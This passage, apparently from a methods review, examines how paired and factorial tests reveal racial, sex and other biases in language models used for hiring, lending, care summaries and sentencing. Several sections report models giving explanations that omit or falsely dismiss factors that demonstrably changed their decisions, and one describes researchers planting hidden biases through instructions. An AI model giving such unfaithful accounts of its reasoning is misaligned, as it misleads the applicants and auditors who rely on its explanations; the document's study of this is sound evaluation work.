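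The last two columns show that the models accepted nearly every candidate under the simple prompt, which left little room for a gap and explains part of the increase. Log odds, the scale Anthropic used in 2023, roughly correct for this. On that scale, Mistral's racial gap nearly tripled, from about 0.17 to 0.49, whereas in percentage points it grew sixfold. Claude Sonnet 4's gap rose from about 0.08 to 0.41. The company text therefore did more than lower acceptance rates, but a simple test with weaker résumés might have revealed some of the gap without mentioning Meta.

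Karvonen and Marks suspected that the models were reacting to the passages on diversity in Meta's text, so they deleted those passages, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Text from Palantir's careers page, for a job in Texas, also produced gaps in favour of Black and female applicants. It is still unclear what about the longer prompt produces the gaps. The researchers did not report a version with equally long but irrelevant text, or one with company text and no instruction against bias. Such an instruction could itself draw attention to race, although the two that explicitly opposed favouring any group didn't prevent the gaps.

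They also tried asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. With Meta's text, this reduced the racial gap to 0.2 points for Gemini and 3.8 for GPT-4o. They then added that the employer had more than 200 applications, could interview only ten people, and wanted roughly the top 10% of IT professionals. The gap rose to 7.4 points for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-4o. Karvonen and Marks describe this as reasoning eliminating the bias and selectivity bringing it back, which fits Gemini much better than GPT-4o. (The reasons that the models wrote never mentioned race or sex.)

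A gap of a few percentage points can be a large relative difference when few applicants succeed. With one of the four instructions, the selective version of GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black applicants and 6.3% of White applicants. The gap is about six points, but Black applicants got twice as many interviews.

The models were often far less selective than instructed. With General Motors' culture text and the same top-10% instruction, Mistral accepted about 65% of applicants. A model that reads one résumé at a time can't know which applicants are the best tenth, so a real employer would need another step to get from 130 acceptances to ten interviews. The experiment did not include that step, which could widen or narrow the gap. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions.

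### A college in place of a name

In another experiment, the researchers removed the names and added one line to each résumé, saying that the applicant was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are not Black. Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta, and the researchers considered all four broadly comparable in academic standing.

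When the prompt included Meta's text, all four open-weight models favoured the applicants from Howard and Morehouse. The average gap was 7.6 points for both Mistral and Gemma 3 12B, and between two and three points for the two larger Gemma models. Deleting every name from the files would not have eliminated the gap.

An applicant's college is a proxy, a permitted detail that carries information about a protected attribute, but it also carries other information. A model might associate Howard with a strong alumni network, or treat Georgetown graduates as less likely to accept a mid-level IT job. Morehouse is a men's college, so naming it also suggests the applicant's sex. Karvonen and Marks can't rule out these explanations by looking only at the decisions, and their best evidence about race comes from the models' internal workings.

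### Shifting race and sex to a neutral value

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in this space of numbers, so that moving along the direction makes the concept more or less present. Karvonen and Marks looked for such directions for race and sex, and then removed the differences along them. For race, the procedure at each layer was:

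1. Run the model on Anthropic's 2023 templates with White and Black applicants, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, so that a few very variable numbers don't dominate, and scale the list to length 1. This is the race direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
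4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation v along u until it reaches the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the race direction. Suppose a model represents each token with only two numbers, and u is (0.6, 0.8). The two groups' averages lie at 5 and 3, so b is 4. An activation of (3, 4) lies at 5, and the edit changes it to (2.4, 3.2), which lies at 4. An activation of (5, 0) lies at 3 and becomes (5.6, 0.8), which also lies at 4. The two activations still differ, but no longer in their position along u.

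The researchers applied the edit for race and sex together, at every token and layer. They chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero, a simpler method, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

With Meta's text, Mistral's average racial gap fell from 11.6 points to 0.6 and reversed to favour White applicants. No average gap exceeded 2.5 points after the edit in any model or setting. The gaps varied more under individual instructions. Under one instruction, Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points after the edit, up from 3.6. Averaging also lets gaps in opposite directions cancel, as some of Mistral's did.

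A paired test of outputs shows that changing a name or college changes decisions. Neutralising the race direction adds evidence about how. Karvonen and Marks had located that direction using Anthropic's templates, which contain neither these résumés nor the alumni line, yet neutralising it removed most of the college gap. There would be little reason to expect this if the models had been reacting only to the quality of the colleges' alumni networks, so it is good evidence that the college affected decisions partly through something the models associate with race.

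Names signal class as well as race, so a direction found by comparing Black and White applicants may include class too. The edit also raised acceptance rates for both groups. With the first instruction, Gemma 3 12B accepted 43% of White and 56% of Black applicants before the edit, and 72% and 73% after it. Removing a preference between groups would not by itself raise both rates this much. Shifting activations by the same amount along an unrelated direction would show how much of the effect was specific to race, but the researchers report no such control.

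The edit only slightly lowers some models' scores on MMLU, a broad exam used to compare models. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. But the edit requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could not try it on Claude, Gemini or GPT-4o. A company that rents those models through a commercial service could not use it as a remedy either.

Karvonen and Marks also looked inside models that had seemed fair with the simple prompt, to see whether features related to race or sex would predict gaps with the realistic one. They found a suggestive correlation but could not draw a conclusion, because there were too few models and too many possible ways of analysing them.

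### Newer models in realistic settings

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. Several 2026 studies have tested parts of a realistic setting. The hiring test by Gao and colleagues used real job postings. Most of its newer models accepted between 40% and 65% of applicants, so their small racial gaps can't be explained by models accepting nearly everyone. In the Japanese test by Hoffstedde and colleagues, all five models favoured women's names, slightly more in finance than in healthcare. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models than either of these studies, but used invented files.

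The gaps mostly run in the same direction as those in Karvonen and Marks, but the racial gaps are much smaller. None of these studies repeats Karvonen and Marks's comparison of the same résumés with and without an employer's culture text, so they don't show whether that text would still produce ten-point gaps in a 2026 model.

### Care records from a London council

Councils in England allocate social care by need, and staff increasingly use language models to summarise notes about people's needs. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested such summaries on real notes from a London local authority. Social workers had written the notes to describe the needs of older people who received care between 2010 and 2020.

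Rickman used Llama 3 to correct the spelling of each note and then produce a second version with the sex changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" throughout. He kept a pair only if both versions had the same number of sentences and the same word counts, ignoring words such as "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, dated from 2024, and the other two were older models for comparison.

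Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. Gemma used 15,065 words about physical health for men and 14,391 for women, and 3,623 words about mental health for men and 3,351 for women. With 3,702 summaries for each sex, the physical health difference is about one extra word for men in every five or six summaries.

The wording differed more than the totals. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") where the man's summary began with his condition. In one pair, the man's summary said he had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". Rickman found that the models invented diagnoses in only 18 of about 1.6 million opportunities,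 so the differences came mainly from leaving things out.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. Averaging over six lengths per note removes some of that variation, and Rickman got similar results from about 400 invented notes.

The study examines only the summaries, so it does not show that women would receive less care. A care worker also meets the person, which may correct a misleading first impression, although Rickman doubts that it always would. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 participants screened résumés with simulated AI systems that preferred some races. The participants followed the systems' recommendations up to 90% of the time. That figure can't be applied to care decisions, because a summary influences a reader less directly than a recommendation does. Researchers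 could measure the summaries' effect on care decisions by randomly giving care workers one summary from each pair and comparing the hours of care they propose.

Rickman also had to discard much of his sample because he used real records. Of the 2,030 notes that were long enough, he kept 617. He removed duplicates, notes over 500 words, which his computer could not handle, and pairs that didn't match after the swap. He also removed notes that would describe a different situation with the sex changed, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy. A paired test requires a detail that can change while everything else stays plausible, and in real life a person's sex is often tied to their other circumstances. The results therefore cover the notes in which sex was easiest to separate from need, and a model might treat men and women differently in the notes he excluded.

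### Agents that were asked to act

An agent is a model that can take several steps and use tools, for example to search a database or request a document. An applicant's name can affect the decision at each step. A lending agent might search the web for an applicant named Washington and find a different person with the same name. It might also ask her for an extra payslip but approve an otherwise identical applicant named Walsh without one.

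Morla and colleagues present AgentFairBench, the source of Vohra and Ravikiran's files, as a test of what agents do. They collected 7,909 decisions from four models on files that differed only in the name. The model either decided directly, reasoned step by step, staged a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or could request more information. A fifth version of the prompt added instructions as long as the reasoning instructions but didn't ask for reasoning, to check whether a longer prompt alone could explain a change.

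Despite the benchmark's name, each decision was a single response. No tools ran, and a model that requested information received none and decided anyway. The researchers acknowledge this and withdraw an earlier description of the test as one of tool use. The test measures whether extra deliberation changes the effect of a name. The gaps generally did not grow with more deliberation, although the test was too small to rule out moderate growth.

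Of 34 combinations of model, area and procedure, four showed a significant difference between groups after correction for multiple tests. All four were in hiring, and in each, profiles with White men's names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 compared with the highest group. In one of the four, the model accepted 50.0% of White men and 64.6% of Black women, a ratio of 0.77, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. But these percentages are based on only 24 profiles run twice, or 24 and 31 acceptances out of 48.

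The option to request information is the most novel part. A bank that asks one group of applicants for more paperwork burdens them even if it eventually approves their applications, and a test of final decisions would miss this. In hiring, the main model requested information about Black women 16.7% of the time and about White women 8.3% of the time, but chance could easily explain the difference.

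The benchmark also shows how a test can misrepresent the setting. For triage, the models had to decide whether to escalate a case. A clinician who reviewed the files rejected three of the cases the researchers had labelled as clear refusals, because triage ranks patients by priority and doesn't turn them away.

Testing a working agent would require running its tools, and the tester must then choose what to hold fixed. Live searches may return different results an hour later, which adds noise. Recorded results avoid that, but if the agent runs a search when the name is Washington that it didn't run when the name was Walsh, there is no recorded result to return.

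### Testing the hiring system instead of the model

Employers usually buy a product that combines a model with a prompt, a cutoff, software that prepares the résumés and a screen for the recruiter. Yashwant and colleagues tested a stand-in for such a product. For each of five jobs, they generated 100 base candidates, about half of them unqualified, and wrote nine more versions of each résumé, changing the candidate's sex, age, distance from work, languages or disability. A language model reduced every résumé to role, skills, speciality, expertise, education and domains, and an embedding model ranked the results against the job description.

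None of those six fields is for a name or an age. If the first step works as intended, much of what the tester changed never reaches the ranking model, so a test of the ranking model alone could find a gap that the whole system doesn't have. Such a test could also miss a gap that the whole system does have, if the first step described the skills of men and women differently, as Gemma did with their illnesses.

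The study reports 90 checks, of which 86 passed, four required investigation and none failed. These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they appear because the researchers ranked each version only against the same version of other candidates. Older women, for example, competed only with older women. If the system had deducted the same number of points from every older woman, their order would not have changed, and the rank-based checks, including the one modelled on the four-fifths rule, would still have passed. Only the comparison of raw scores could reveal such a penalty. The shifts in raw scores were at most 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1, all in favour of the altered versions.

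Every altered version changed at least two attributes. The version with the largest shift described an older, disabled woman, so the result can't be traced to any one of these attributes. Between 8% and 16% of the candidates in the top ten fell out of it when their details changed. Some of this may come from the rewriting itself. A placebo version, reworded without changing the person's details, would have measured that effect. One of the four flagged results concerned the unaltered résumés, so it indicates a problem with the ranking in general.

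Yashwant and colleagues call their results a worked example, which does not measure any particular product. Tan and colleagues, who found large differences between models, recommend testing each deployment separately. The 2025 results support this, since GPT-4o's racial gap with Meta's text ranged from about one to ten points depending on which instruction against bias the prompt contained. Customers can therefore learn little about a vendor's product from a fairness score for GPT-4o.

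The signal must also suit what the product reads. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests software that scores the work of contact-centre staff. The tests change a worker's name and pronouns, add a few Spanish words to what the worker says, or mention that the worker uses a screen reader.

When testing a product, it makes sense to start with a fully controlled pair and add the real prompt, the document reader, the retrieved files and the recruiter one at a time, running the pair again after each. If a gap appears when the retrieved files are added, the tester knows to look for the cause at that step. Testing only the finished product would be closer to what applicants experience, but could not locate the cause.

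Outsiders can rarely do this, because they see only the form that applicants fill in. Unlike a model on its own, a recruitment system also stores applications, and it may flag or merge two that differ only in the name. A vendor can avoid this by running each application on a separate copy of the system. An outsider would have to vary other details of the résumés too and rely on averages over many applications.

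## Which case facts a decision turns on, and whether the model says so

Suppose a paired test shows that Lakisha Washington's name did not affect a model's decision to refuse her a loan. The refusal must then depend on something else, such as her $52,000 income, her six years in the same job or the credit-card payment she missed last spring. A tester can change each of these facts as easily as the name, measure how much weight it carries, and compare the results with the reasons the model wrote for its decisions.

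The simplest approach is to change one fact at a time. The tester removes the missed payment and runs the file again, then restores the missed payment and raises the income instead. Each comparison is an ordinary paired test, but its result applies only to the file the tester started with. A missed payment may lead the model to refuse an otherwise strong application but make no difference to one it would refuse anyway.

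In a factorial design, the tester varies several facts together and runs every combination. Two facts with two values each give four versions of a file. Suppose a tester runs the four versions many times, and the model approves them at these rates:

| | Missed payment | No missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income $52,000 | 40% | 50% |
| Income $70,000 | 55% | 90% |

A clean payment record raises the approval rate by 10 percentage points at the lower income and 35 at the higher one. The main effect of a clean record is the average of the two, 22.5 points. The main effect of the higher income is 27.5 points, the average of 15 and 40. The interaction, which is how much the effect of one fact depends on the other, is 35 − 10 = 25 points. A tester who changed one fact at a time in Washington's file would have measured gains of 10 and 15 points and expected 65% approval with both changes, but the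 actual rate is 90%.

The same numbers can be written as a regression, where C is 1 for a clean record and I is 1 for the higher income:

approval rate = 40 + 10C + 15I + 25(C × I)

A factorial design needs fewer runs than separate tests of the same precision because every run helps to estimate both main effects. But the number of versions doubles with each added two-valued fact, so ten such facts give 1,024 versions. When there are many facts, testers usually run a random selection of the combinations and estimate each fact's weight by regression, which leaves less data for estimating interactions.

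An interaction can also appear because approval rates stop at 100%. On the log-odds scale, which has no upper limit, a clean record in this example adds 0.41 at the lower income and 2.0 at the higher one, so the interaction is not just a ceiling effect.

### A race effect measured in credit-score points

A weight is easier to judge when it is expressed in units of a fact that lenders are allowed to use. To convert it, the tester divides one effect by another:

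equivalent = gap between groups / effect of one unit of the permitted fact

If a model approves Black applicants six percentage points less often, and each additional $1,000 of income raises approval by half a point, a Black applicant needs $12,000 more income to have the same chance.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made this calculation with credit scores in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They took real applications from the data that US lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act and added a stated race and a credit score to each. They varied the two independently, so they could compare the same application across every combination. Among applicants with average credit scores, GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points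 higher for them. The researchers calculated that a Black applicant would need a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate.

The 120-point figure is out of date. The 2025 revision, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, gives equivalents of about 52 credit-score points for approval and 22 for the interest rate. The gaps of 8.5 and 0.35 percentage points are the same in both versions, so the change must come from the conversion. The 8.5-point gap corresponds to 120 credit-score points if each credit-score point raises approval by 0.07 percentage points, and to 52 if each raises it by 0.16. When the permitted fact has a small effect, the equivalent is very sensitive to the estimate of that effect, so it is safer to report the gap as well.

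GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap rose to 13.3 points for applicants with low credit scores, and its interest-rate gap rose from 0.35 to 0.47 points. A ceiling could explain part of the rise in the approval gap, if the model approved nearly everyone with a good score, but interest rates have no such ceiling.

Bowen and colleagues found similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and when they replaced the stated race with names or with cities with different Black populations. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest-rate gap to 0.14 points. The researchers do not expect banks to give an unmodified model the applicant's race, and they treat the mortgage task as a testbed.

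Later lending tests don't simply repeat this result. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) also stated the applicant's race in simulated mortgage files, and counted the files for which a model recommended different interest rates. The count includes differences of any size, in either direction, so ordinary variation between runs could raise it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 paired mortgage prompts with racially distinctive names, 20 levels of credit score and 15 ratios of loan to property value. Its title suggests that a model's decisions can be fair while its inner workings are biased, which a test of decisions alone would miss.

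Two other studies from 2026 found differences in the opposite direction. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, models rated loan files with Black names slightly higher, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants described as belonging to an ethnic minority 6.0 points more often. A bank therefore could not assume that its own model has the penalty Bowen and colleagues found, which is a result about particular models and prompts.

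### Precedent and sympathy in an appeal

Factorial designs work equally well for legal decisions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case's four versions varied how sympathetically the defendant was portrayed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

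Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Students who had taken part in the same experiment responded like GPT-4o, while the professional judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call GPT-4o a formalist judge, meaning one who decides by legal rules rather than by the appeal of the parties.

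That label is broader than the experiment supports, because the experiment used one appeal and one way of making a defendant sympathetic. The comparison with human judges is also small, with about eight judges per version if each judge decided only one.

### Sixty-five facts in Chinese criminal cases

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, varied far more facts, across many cases. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and chose 65 facts that should not affect the punishment, with 161 possible values in total. Some facts concern the people involved, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, and others the procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. In each judgment, the researchers rewrote the sentence that conveyed a fact once for each possible value, which gave 177,100 versions (1,100 × 161). For some facts, they left out crimes to which the fact is legally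 relevant, as a defendant's occupation can be in a bribery case.

They gave the versions to 16 models and asked for prison sentences. This was a very large set of one-at-a-time changes rather than a factorial design, so it measures weights but not interactions. For each fact they fitted a regression:

ln(months + 1) = α × (changed fact) + (a constant for each case) + error

The constant accounts for everything that stays the same within a case, so the regression compares each judgment only with altered copies of itself. Because of the logarithm, α measures a proportional effect, so an α of 0.05 means that the change lengthens the sentence by about 5%.

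The 65 facts have 161 values in total, and one value of each fact serves as the reference, which leaves 96 comparisons per model. About ten of these would be significant at the 10% level by chance alone. Hu and colleagues therefore tested whether each model had more significant results than chance would produce, and 14 of the 15 models that they ran at temperature zero did. The test treats the comparisons as independent, but an odd set of answers for a reference value would affect every comparison that uses it, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears.

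The defendant's wealth significantly affected sentences in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age did so in only one. Where the defendant's sex mattered, women usually received shorter sentences. Defendants with rural household registration usually received longer ones. Both patterns match earlier findings about human courts. The level of the court was among the most influential facts, even though the crime in the file was the same. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model may have learned to associate them with longer sentences.

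The models also did poorly at the task itself, giving sentences that differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months. Models with more accurate sentences tended to show more biases, while models whose sentences changed more often when a fact changed tended to show fewer. Hu and colleagues suggest that random variation can hide a bias. These correlations are only suggestive because so few models were tested, but random variation can hide a bias in any paired test.

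### A model that ignores merit can look fair

A model that approves everyone, refuses everyone or decides at random has no racial gap. A tester therefore needs to confirm that a model's decisions respond to facts that ought to matter before treating a small gap between names as evidence of fairness. The aid study that varied the cause of need included such a check, and its models responded strongly to the cause.

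Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested this in résumé screening. He asked 13 model variants, from the free versions of eight AI services, to score résumés from 1 to 100. He submitted three résumés with the names removed, from a finance manager, an HR manager and a call-centre manager in banking, for each of three jobs: finance director, HR manager and head of a fraud division. A competent screener should give higher scores to candidates whose experience suits the job.

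For the HR job, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the HR manager 83, the call-centre manager 61 and the finance manager 24. xAI's Grok 3 scored them 92, 92 and 89. Grok had looked unusually fair in Webster's earlier test of names. For the finance and HR jobs, its average score for each of six combinations of race and sex was identical to its score for the same résumé without a name.

In another test, Webster wrote two résumés for the finance director job, both for service industry workers with no relevant experience. One résumé contained finance terms in nonsensical contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave the plain résumé 15 and the one with the finance terms 92. Mistral's slower model scored them 10 and 89.5, while GPT-4o gave both a low score.

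Webster's results suggest that Grok relied on professional vocabulary but could not tell which profession it belonged to. He goes further and describes Grok as having no ability to tell relevant from irrelevant experience, but a model with no such ability would not have given the plain service résumé 15. Grok's scores for identical résumés varied by close to 0%, although Webster calls them unstable because their intraclass correlation, a reliability statistic, was 0.08. That statistic compares differences between candidates with differences between runs, so it can be low when a model gives almost everyone the same score.

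Three résumés and a few runs of each are too few to rank the services dependably, and the models are from 2025. (Webster now works as a contractor for Microsoft, whose Copilot was among the services he tested.) But the check is easy to add to any paired test. A bank that compares names could also run its files with half the income or twice the debt, and report the two effects together. If halving the income changes nothing, the bank can learn very little from the result for names.

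A factorial design includes this check automatically. Bowen and colleagues found that credit scores had the most weight in GPT-4 Turbo's recommended interest rates, while debt and the size of the loan relative to the property's value had less. The 2024 version of their paper also reported that the model's approvals matched those of real lenders for 92.3% of applications. This match rate is weaker evidence, because a model that approved everyone would also match often if the lenders had approved most applicants.

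### Comparing stated reasons with measured influence

When the same researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications, it answered that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals", but its decisions in their experiment depended on race. A general statement like this is poor evidence about any single decision. A chain of thought is more specific because the model writes it about the application in question.

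Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated procedure to find facts that change a model's decisions but seldom appear among its stated reasons. It doesn't need a person to guess the facts in advance. For each model and task, it works as follows:

1. Software sorts the cases into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 cases and proposes factors that might sway a decision. It does not see any decisions.
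2. Another model writes two versions of each test case, one that strengthens the factor and one that weakens or reverses it. A judging model rejects factors whose two versions differ too much in other ways. This removed 42% of the candidates.
3. The model under test decides the original cases. The procedure drops any factor that it cites as a reason in more than 30% of them.
4. The model decides both versions of a growing number of cases, and McNemar's test checks whether the discordant pairs lean in one direction.
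5. A further model reads the chains of thought in the discordant pairs. The procedure flags the factor if it significantly shifts decisions and the model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of those pairs.

Repeating a fact from the file does not count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does.

Each run tested between 30 and 190 factors, so the researchers used the Bonferroni correction and required a p-value between about 0.0003 and 0.0016, depending on the number. Checking the results repeatedly as cases accumulate creates further opportunities for a false alarm. They therefore set a much stricter threshold for early checks:

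threshold = 2 × (1 − Φ(z / √t))

Here t is the share of the cases used so far, z is the cutoff for the final threshold on the normal curve, and Φ gives the area under that curve. If the final threshold is 0.001, a result halfway through must have a p-value below about 0.000003 to end the test. The procedure also stops testing a factor when its chance of becoming significant falls below 1%. Together, these rules saved about a third of the computation.

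The tasks were hiring (1,336 résumés), loan approval (2,500 applications) and university admission (1,500 applications). The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. The procedure flagged 52 effects of between 1.5 and 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. Every flagged effect of sex favoured women, and every flagged effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The 52 include overlapping results, because the procedure often tested the same attribute in several ways, such as changing a pronoun in one test and a first name in another.

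In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence gave them a minority religion instead of a majority one. It cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs in which its decision changed. In one such pair, it described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an overriding problem in one version and as a weakness outweighed by his creditworthiness in the other.

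In another pair, Claude's reasoning changed with the applicant's ethnicity. A janitor applied for a motorcycle loan and reported an income of $156,564. When the application called him Caucasian, Claude found this income implausible for a janitor, suspected fraud and refused the loan. When it called him African American, Claude described the same income as strong and approved the loan.

The procedure also found effects that a standard test of race and sex would have missed. Both Gemma models and Gemini approved loans 2.1 to 4.8 points more often when the application was in correct English than when it contained grammatical errors. Both Gemma models also approved applications with a formal tone more often than those with a casual one, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. In hiring, QwQ-32B favoured candidates who knew Spanish by 4.0 points, although the job did not require it. As with dialect, a bank could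 disadvantage immigrants because of the way they write, even if the model did not respond to names.

### How often should a model cite a factor?

A low citation rate does not always mean that the model left out a reason. The models answered once per version, at a temperature of 0.7, so some decisions would have differed between versions even if the factor had stayed the same. In those pairs, the factor made no difference, so the model had no reason to cite it.

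The number of such pairs can be estimated. Multiplying the effect by the number of pairs tested gives how many more discordant pairs (those where the two decisions differ) went in one direction than in the other, an excess that chance would not produce. Combining this excess with the p-value in McNemar's formula gives the approximate total number of discordant pairs. The table applies this calculation to the published results.

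| Factor | Model | Effect in points | Discordant pairs | Excess in one direction | Cited in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority religion, loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 | about 350 | about 92 | 12.4% |
| Minority ethnicity, loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | about 150 | about 89 | 1.7% |
| Formal tone, loans | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 | about 125 | about 66 | 2.4% |
| Correct English, loans | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 | about 215 | about 77 | 1.0% |
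| Spanish, hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 | about 85 | about 47 | 11.8% |

Claude cited religion in 12.4% of about 350 pairs, or 43. If all 43 were among the 92 or so pairs that chance cannot explain, it cited religion in nearly half of the pairs where religion mattered. This is the most favourable reading, but it is consistent with the published figures. No such reading is possible for ethnicity, which the model cited in only two or three pairs although it must have mattered in at least 89. The results for tone and correct English are similarly clear. Running each version several times would show which cases depend on the factor, and the tester could then measure how often the model cites it in those cases alone.

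The confidence intervals in the paper can make the findings look less certain than they are, because Arcuschin and colleagues calculated them with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is meant for two independent groups and doesn't account for the pairing. Only 35 of the 52 intervals exclude zero, which makes a third of the findings look doubtful. For religion, they report an interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points, whereas the p-value from the paired test implies roughly 2.2 to 5.2.

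### Weaknesses of generated pairs and judging models

The more serious doubt is that the pairs may differ in more than the factor being tested. In the published example about tone, the casual applicant wants to "take a nice vacation, just relax and have some great times", while the formal applicant wants a much-needed vacation that will allow his family and him to recharge. The formal version also adds a family and a need for rest. The Spanish version of a résumé added experience in translating documents, which an employer might value in itself. The judging model had approved both factors.

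Another check in the paper shows why readers need a comparison group to judge the size of an effect. The researchers regenerated the résumé pairs three times for nine factors and ran them on Gemma 3 12B at temperature zero. The four factors concerning race, sex and Spanish, which the procedure had flagged elsewhere, had an average effect of 1.6 points. Five ordinary factors that it had not flagged, such as willingness to relocate and a professional email address, averaged 2.0. For this model, a signal that the candidate was Black was worth 2.2 points, about as much as basic skills in Microsoft Office, which were worth 1.8.

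The procedure also misses many effects, because it tests only factors that the proposing model suggests and is deliberately strict. In five repeated runs on Gemma 3 12B, it found an effect of sex every time, effects of correct English and formal tone four times each, and an effect of ethnicity only twice. The researchers also planted hidden biases in Gemma 3 27B by instructing it to favour certain applicants without saying so. The procedure caught 34 of the 40 biases. But the researchers had told the model to *always* approve or reject based on the factor, so this result is weak evidence that the procedure would catch effects of three points.

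The model that checked the reasoning agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 samples. When it erred, it tended to report a citation where the humans saw none, which would make the procedure discard real findings. This problem particularly affects Grok 4.1 Fast, which comments on applicants' demographics far more often than the other models. It did so for one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok tended to note an applicant's background and call it irrelevant.

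The procedure counts a dismissal as a citation, so it would drop such a factor even if the factor changed Grok's decisions. An explanation that dismisses an applicant's ethnicity as irrelevant is false if ethnicity changed the decision, and arguably worse than one that doesn't mention it. To catch this, a tester has to record whether the model cites a factor for, against or as irrelevant, and compare that with the direction of the measured effect.

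### Asking which change would reverse the decision

A tester could ask the model what would have led to a different decision, instead of reading its reasons. The answer would be useful to a refused applicant, and the tester can check it by making that change.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on three small prediction tasks. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from age and education, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its size and rooms, and whether a patient had heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible combinations of facts. The researchers ran every combination, so they knew exactly where each model's answer changed and the smallest change to the facts that would change it.

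The researchers then showed a model its own prediction, asked it to revise the facts so that it would have predicted the opposite, and tested the revised facts in a new session. The revision usually reversed the prediction, but it was much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 reversed its prediction every time, but its revisions for heart disease exceeded the smallest sufficient change by an average of half the full range of the data. When asked how a house it had predicted to be below $1.5 million could have passed that price, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. On average, the models found the smallest sufficient change in 2.9% of cases.

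When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the models often made changes that were too small. In the income task, the share of revisions that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. The models found the smallest sufficient change more often, in 14.9% of cases on average, but no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Unstable predictions don't explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the revisions that originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

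If the same thing happens with loans, Washington might be told that she would have qualified with an income of $200,000, which is true but useless. Or she might be told that $53,000 would have been enough, take a job that pays that much, and be refused again. The tasks involved only two to four facts, and a loan file has many more, so there is little reason to expect better answers about loans.

A tester with access to the model can find the income threshold without asking for it. If the model refuses Washington at $52,000 and approves her at $60,000, the tester can try $56,000, and then $54,000 or $58,000 depending on the result. A few more steps are enough to locate the threshold to within a few hundred dollars, as long as a higher income never hurts her chances and the tester runs each file several times, since answers vary most near the threshold. Testing other facts the same way may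 show that Washington could be approved with either $5,000 more income or the same income and no missed payment.

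## What a difference between paired cases proves about criteria

A tester who finds that Lakisha Washington would have got her loan with $5,000 more income has learned something about her file. That result alone doesn't establish whether the model applies a general rule about income, and the same is true when changing only the name changes the decision. How much a paired test can show about a general rule depends partly on what exactly it estimates.

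Let s be the signal, here the name, and x the rest of the file. If p(s, x) is the probability that the model approves the application, the effect of the name in one file is

τ(x) = p(Walsh, x) − p(Washington, x)

A paired test over n files estimates the average of these effects:

average effect = [τ(x₁) + τ(x₂) + … + τ(xₙ)] / n

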